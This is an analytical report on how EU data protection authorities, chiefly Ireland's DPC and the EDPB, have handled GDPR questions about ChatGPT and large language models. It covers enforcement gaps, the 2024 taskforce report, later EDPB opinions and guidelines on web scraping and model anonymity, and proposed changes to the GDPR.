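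noyb makes a broader accusation, that Ireland has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". In a statement that PPC Land quotes, it supports this with the claim that only 0.6% of the billions in fines were ever collected. The DPC puts its total fines since May 2018 at 4.04 billion euros, so 0.6% would be about 24 million.

The low figure for collected fines is a poor measure of enforcement because it reflects litigation more than the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) willingness to impose fines. The DPC explains that it passes fines on to the Irish state only once the courts have confirmed them, and companies have appealed against many of the largest. In 2025 Ireland accounted for €531 million of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, although nearly all of Ireland's total came from one decision against TikTok.

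Appeals may not explain the whole gap, though. PPC Land also cites an Alliance Risk count in which courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about 2.8 billion of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced across Europe. Luxembourg's annulled fine against Amazon makes up 746 million of that, which leaves roughly 2 billion at most for Ireland, about half of what noyb's figure implies is uncollected. Either the count omits some appeals or many Irish fines are uncollected for another reason, such as needing confirmation by a court.

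The statistic hardly matters for OpenAI, because Ireland has not fined it. The lack of a visible inquiry almost three years after the transfer is much better evidence for the critics.

### What Ireland has done about AI

The best argument for the one-stop-shop is that without a lead authority, a company can face separate cases in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area. Regulators could demand different changes to the same model, and a company cannot easily train a separate model for each country.

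The other DPAs can also still influence the lead authority's decisions. When they objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp's transparency, the EDPB settled the dispute and required the DPC to impose a higher fine than it had planned, which came to 225 million euros in 2021. The taskforce could not have produced such a result. But no Irish draft decision on OpenAI is known, so the other DPAs have had nothing to object to. None of them is known to have used the GDPR's urgency procedure against OpenAI since the transfer either.

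The DPC has been more active towards other AI companies. In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. According to Christakis, by the time Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection process, and had added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. The DPC changed how the training worked before it began, although Meta still trained on the posts without the consent that some people thought it needed.

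Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into X's AI training in 2025, even though X had promised in 2024 to stop training Grok on European users' posts. The DPC is therefore able and willing to investigate how a company trains its models, so a general reluctance to deal with AI is a weaker explanation for the absence of an inquiry into OpenAI.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) already supervised Meta and X when they started using Europeans' posts for AI, so it could intervene early. OpenAI had trained and launched ChatGPT long before Ireland became responsible for it. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains that its supervision unit prefers companies to discuss new products with it voluntarily, so that it can try to identify serious risks before the products launch in Europe. This can help with OpenAI's next product,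 possibly more than a fine several years later would, but it cannot establish whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022.

The DPC's workload is probably another part of the explanation. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of 29 million euros for that year. New cases rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, and the DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 in 2024. With that workload it has to choose which inquiries to pursue, and it has evidently given others priority over one into ChatGPT's launch.

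### Will the new deadlines help?

The EU has adopted a separate regulation on the procedure for cross-border GDPR cases, which the Council of the EU approved in November 2025. It generally gives regulators 15 months to investigate, plus up to 12 more for the most complex cases, or 12 months for cases that qualify for a simpler procedure. Before the regulation was adopted, PPC Land reported that critics expected the proposal to add about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

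The deadlines should make it harder for a lead authority to leave a complaint undecided for years. But they apply only from April 2027, when noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT will be almost three years old and its second about two. They also do little about the problem in the Italian case, because the new rules cover only cross-border cases as the GDPR defines them, which require an establishment in the EU. A national DPA investigating a company without one gets no deadline, and can still lose its case if the company opens one before the decision is ready.

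## Did its non-binding views clarify the law on large language models?

The taskforce's May 2024 report said that AI developers were responsible for personal data their users typed in, and that a disclaimer did not excuse false statements about people. It did not settle whether the GDPR allowed developers to train a model on text copied from the web. The EDPB gave a more useful answer to that question seven months later, in a different document.

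### What the taskforce wrote

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of which developers collect by web scraping, using software that copies public web pages. Those pages contain personal data about people who may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent, to use this data. A company relying on this basis has to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights and interests do not outweigh its own.

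The taskforce divided the process into five stages, which Global Relay lists as collecting training data, preparing it, training, handling prompts and outputs, and training on prompts. Each stage needs a legal basis. The division helps because a company may have good grounds for processing a user's question and much weaker ones for copying a stranger's old forum posts.

On scraping, the taskforce thought that safeguards could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour. Its examples, according to William Fry, were precise collection criteria, excluding certain kinds of data and sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data. OpenAI would have to prove that its safeguards worked. The taskforce was firm about the test and the burden of proof, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had passed or indicate how much filtering would be enough. Verdict (2024) reported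 that OpenAI's scraping was "still not compliant" with EU rules, although the taskforce had left that question to the national investigations.

Processing sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, requires a specific exception as well as a legal basis. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The taskforce wrote that data does not qualify merely because anyone can access it. A newspaper article about a politician's illness is public, for example, but the politician may never have disclosed the illness. The taskforce stated this view firmly, and it makes the exception harder to rely on for anyone who scrapes the web. The taskforce also accepted that nobody could examine each dataset case by case, and wanted companies to use safeguards such as filters. This left the legal status of any sensitive data that the safeguards missed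 unclear.

The taskforce also said that OpenAI could not pass responsibility for GDPR compliance to users through a clause in its terms of service making them answerable for their inputs, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* reported. The operator of a public chatbot has to expect people to enter personal data. If the model later repeats that data to someone else, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its rules prohibited the input. This follows fairly directly from the GDPR, which holds whoever decides why and how to process data responsible for it.

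A company that gets people's data from another source normally has to inform them. Article 14(5)(b) provides an exemption if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For scraped data, the taskforce thought that it was "usually not practicable or possible to inform each data subject" and that a company could use the exemption if it met all the conditions. It did not decide whether OpenAI met them. It did say that OpenAI had to tell ChatGPT's users clearly that it might train on their chats.

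Accuracy was harder to clarify. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but users may still take its answers as fact. OpenAI therefore had to warn them that the text could be "biased or made up". These warnings were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to a passage quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. This tells developers that a disclaimer alone is not enough, but not what error rate or correction procedure would be.

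The taskforce's most demanding statement was that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* said this could have far-reaching consequences. The taskforce noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasing false data when correcting it was not technically feasible, and it wanted OpenAI to keep improving how people could exercise their rights. But it did not decide whether erasure was an acceptable substitute for correction. If technical impossibility is no excuse, it is hard to see how it could justify withholding a correction. William Fry seems right that the report "merely scratches the surface" of this area.

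### Could it have gone further?

The obvious criticisms are that the taskforce's views were preliminary, did not bind data protection authorities, and did not settle whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful. Global Relay thought there were still "more questions than answers".

The taskforce had a good reason not to judge OpenAI. Several DPAs had open investigations, and the Garante was still more than five months from its decision. The taskforce had no power to decide these cases, and it would have been improper to announce a result while the responsible authorities were still hearing OpenAI's side. It also had not yet examined the measures OpenAI had described for dealing with the fairness problems.

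That defence does not cover the general questions. Regulators can explain what a company must do to correct a false statement, or how to weigh a safeguard, without deciding whether OpenAI has complied. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), for example, covers AI models in general and leaves individual cases to the DPAs, but it examines legitimate interests in much more detail than the taskforce did.

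The EDPB also produced the opinion quickly. Ireland's DPC requested it on 4 September 2024, and the EDPB adopted it on 17 December. The GDPR requires such opinions within eight weeks of a complete request, extendable by six weeks. The taskforce had no comparable deadline.

The EDPB may not issue a second opinion on the same matter, so it had to check for an earlier one before accepting the request. It concluded that it had not yet answered the DPC's questions, two of which were about legitimate interests. It evidently did not regard the taskforce's report as having settled them.

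### Did the later guidance follow the report?

A better defence of the taskforce is that it started a common position which the EDPB then developed. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on web scraping, EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). On the main points, the three texts compare as follows:

| | Taskforce report, May 2024 | Opinion 28/2024, December 2024 | Draft Guidelines 03/2026, July 2026 |
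|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for scraped data | Precise collection criteria; excluded categories and sources; deletion or anonymisation | Similar exclusions, plus respecting sites that object to scraping, opt-out lists, and a delay between collection and use | Similar measures, some of them listed under data minimisation as well |
| Informing people | Exemption could apply if a company meets all its conditions | Exemption strictly limited to cases that fully meet its conditions | Companies might not have to inform people individually, depending on how they design the processing |
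| Accuracy | Warnings help but are not enough | No separate section | Use reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate it before training |

The positions are broadly consistent, and a company that had followed the taskforce's advice on scraping in 2024 would not have had to reverse its approach later. But similar wording does not prove that the taskforce influenced the later texts, because national DPAs were involved in all three and some of the same people may have worked on them.

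The opinion's footnotes are better evidence. The EDPB cites the taskforce's report at least four times, for the division into stages, the meaning of fairness, the information exemption, and the point about publicly accessible sensitive data. Two of these points were not new. The footnote on fairness also cites older EDPB guidelines with the same definition, and the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in a case about Meta that sensitive data counts as made public by a person only if they clearly intended it. For the stages and the exemption, the EDPB cites only the report. Its list of safeguards for web scraping, where the two documents look most alike, does not cite the report.

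The link to the web scraping guidelines is less direct. According to Secure Privacy's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, they build on the opinion and the EDPB's 2024 guidelines on legitimate interests. The web scraping guidelines recommend "defining precise collection criteria", as the taskforce had, and the opinion's list of scraping measures doesn't use that wording. This suggests a connection with the taskforce, but the evidence is modest because the phrase is ordinary regulatory language.

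### Where the later texts changed the advice

The EDPB changed how safeguards count in the balancing test. The taskforce had presented its examples as measures that could tip the balance in the company's favour. In the opinion, the EDPB added a warning that the taskforce had not given, that companies should not confuse these extra measures with what the GDPR already requires. The guidelines then listed precise collection criteria and filters among the ways to comply with data minimisation, the duty to use only the personal data that a purpose requires. A developer that filters out medical forums, for instance, may only have met that duty, and may need to do something else to pass the balancing test.

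The opinion also made the rest of the test more concrete:

- Developing a conversational agent can be a legitimate interest.
- If a company could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary.
- Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it.

Companies welcomed the result, although it left them with much uncertainty. Bertuzzi and Newman (2024) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were relieved not to need people's consent, and summarised the EDPB's answer on legitimate interests as "yes, but ...". *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by the lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, said that organisations had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions and were "partway there".

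The taskforce considered whether a company could avoid writing to millions of people, and the guidelines also cover what it should publish instead. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that developers get no blanket exemption and should publish a notice listing their sources. If they leave sources out, the notice has to explain why, according to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*.

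They also propose a way to handle sensitive data that gets past the filters. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data to search engines within the limits of what they can do. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to small amounts of sensitive data that a developer scrapes by accident, if the developer has taken measures to prevent its collection and spread. Each developer still has to check whether the ruling fits its case. This is probably the biggest advance on the taskforce's report, because any sizeable scraped dataset is almost certain to contain some sensitive data.

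Progress on accuracy has been slower. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) describes the guidelines as covering both scraped data and the model's outputs. But the measures it summarises all concern the data used to build the model. They would have done little to protect Arve Hjalmar Holmen from ChatGPT's false claims that he had committed crimes, because a model trained only on reliable sources can still combine true details into a false story.

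Correction and erasure also remain difficult. A developer can filter what a model writes about a person but cannot currently remove that person's data from the model itself. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn something, but objects that it did not always adjust its requirements to match. The taskforce had rejected technical impossibility as an excuse two years earlier, and the EDPB had still not fully reconciled that position with its admission.

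The guidelines are not final either. The EDPB put them out for public consultation as a first version and may change the text.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The taskforce did not address whether a trained model itself contains personal data, a question that affects most of the others. A language model consists of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It does not keep a copy of its training text as a database would, but people can sometimes get it to reproduce parts of that text, including names and contact details.

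Two months after the taskforce reported, Hamburg's DPA argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, people can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot writes about them, but they have no such rights over the model. Unlawful training also would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The EDPB took a different position in December. It wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that DPAs have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the chance of extracting anyone's training data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary queries, must be insignificant. DPAs should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can access. If a company cannot show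 that it took effective measures to anonymise its model, a DPA can conclude that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The EDPB's view is more convincing than Hamburg's, at least as a general rule. The EDPB cites experiments in which researchers extracted training data from language models, and these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models never hold personal data. Hamburg's view is more plausible for a particular model when serious attempts to extract data from it have failed, and the EDPB's test allows for such cases.

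OpenAI could face very different consequences for the same scraping depending on whether its models contain personal data, a question the taskforce had not addressed. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach may make its later use unlawful too. If the company can show that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, however the company trained it. For unlawful training, the EDPB lists possible remedies ranging from a fine to deleting the training data or even the model, where that is proportionate.

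The test for anonymity is also changing. The opinion relied partly on criteria from 2014. Secure Privacy reports that the EDPB adopted draft guidelines updating those criteria on the same day it adopted its draft guidelines on scraping.

### Did the authorities converge?

The DPC's request for an EDPB opinion is the most direct evidence of the taskforce's effect. In September 2024, less than four months after the report, the DPC told the EDPB that national authorities had "no harmonised position" on these questions. The DPC had some reason to stress disagreement, since it wanted the opinion to resolve it, but it was also OpenAI's lead authority and well placed to know what its colleagues thought. National guidance on AI training was generally cautious but differed notably in how it interpreted legitimate interests.

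The opinion reduced the disagreement but did not end it. DPAs must take "utmost account" of it, which gives it more weight than the taskforce's preliminary views. Yet in May 2025 two authorities reacted differently to Meta's plan to train AI on European users' public posts. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz read the DPC's statement as implying that the DPC did not object, even to Meta's reliance on legitimate interests. Hamburg's DPA then sent Meta a hearing letter, which gives a company the chance to respond before an authority acts.

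Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable, because a balancing test depends on the facts and reasonable regulators can weigh them differently. The taskforce could have reduced it by working through a few examples, such as a model trained without social media profiles, and explaining which interests would probably prevail in each.

### Could new legislation settle the question?

The EU may resolve the dispute over legal basis by changing the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission's text kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, adopted a joint opinion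 on the package on 10 February 2026.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then considered going further. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), published on 21 September, a leaked draft from Ireland's Council presidency would generally put AI companies' interests ahead of people's right to data protection. Companies would not need consent, even from people who had never been their customers. Max Schrems called this "digital expropriation". noyb is campaigning against the change, so its summary probably gives the least favourable reading of the draft, but it published the leaked text too. It also reported that many governments informally agreed with the approach.

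If the Council's version became law in the form noyb describes, companies would have much less need to prove that, with their safeguards, their interests outweigh people's rights, and the taskforce's advice on scraping would lose most of its importance. The Commission's version would change less, because DPAs would still have to weigh each company's interests against those rights. Neither version, as described, would settle how accurate a chatbot has to be about people or how a developer should correct a false statement.

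In late September 2026 the proposal was still with the Council, which has to agree on a final text with the European Parliament before the GDPR can change.
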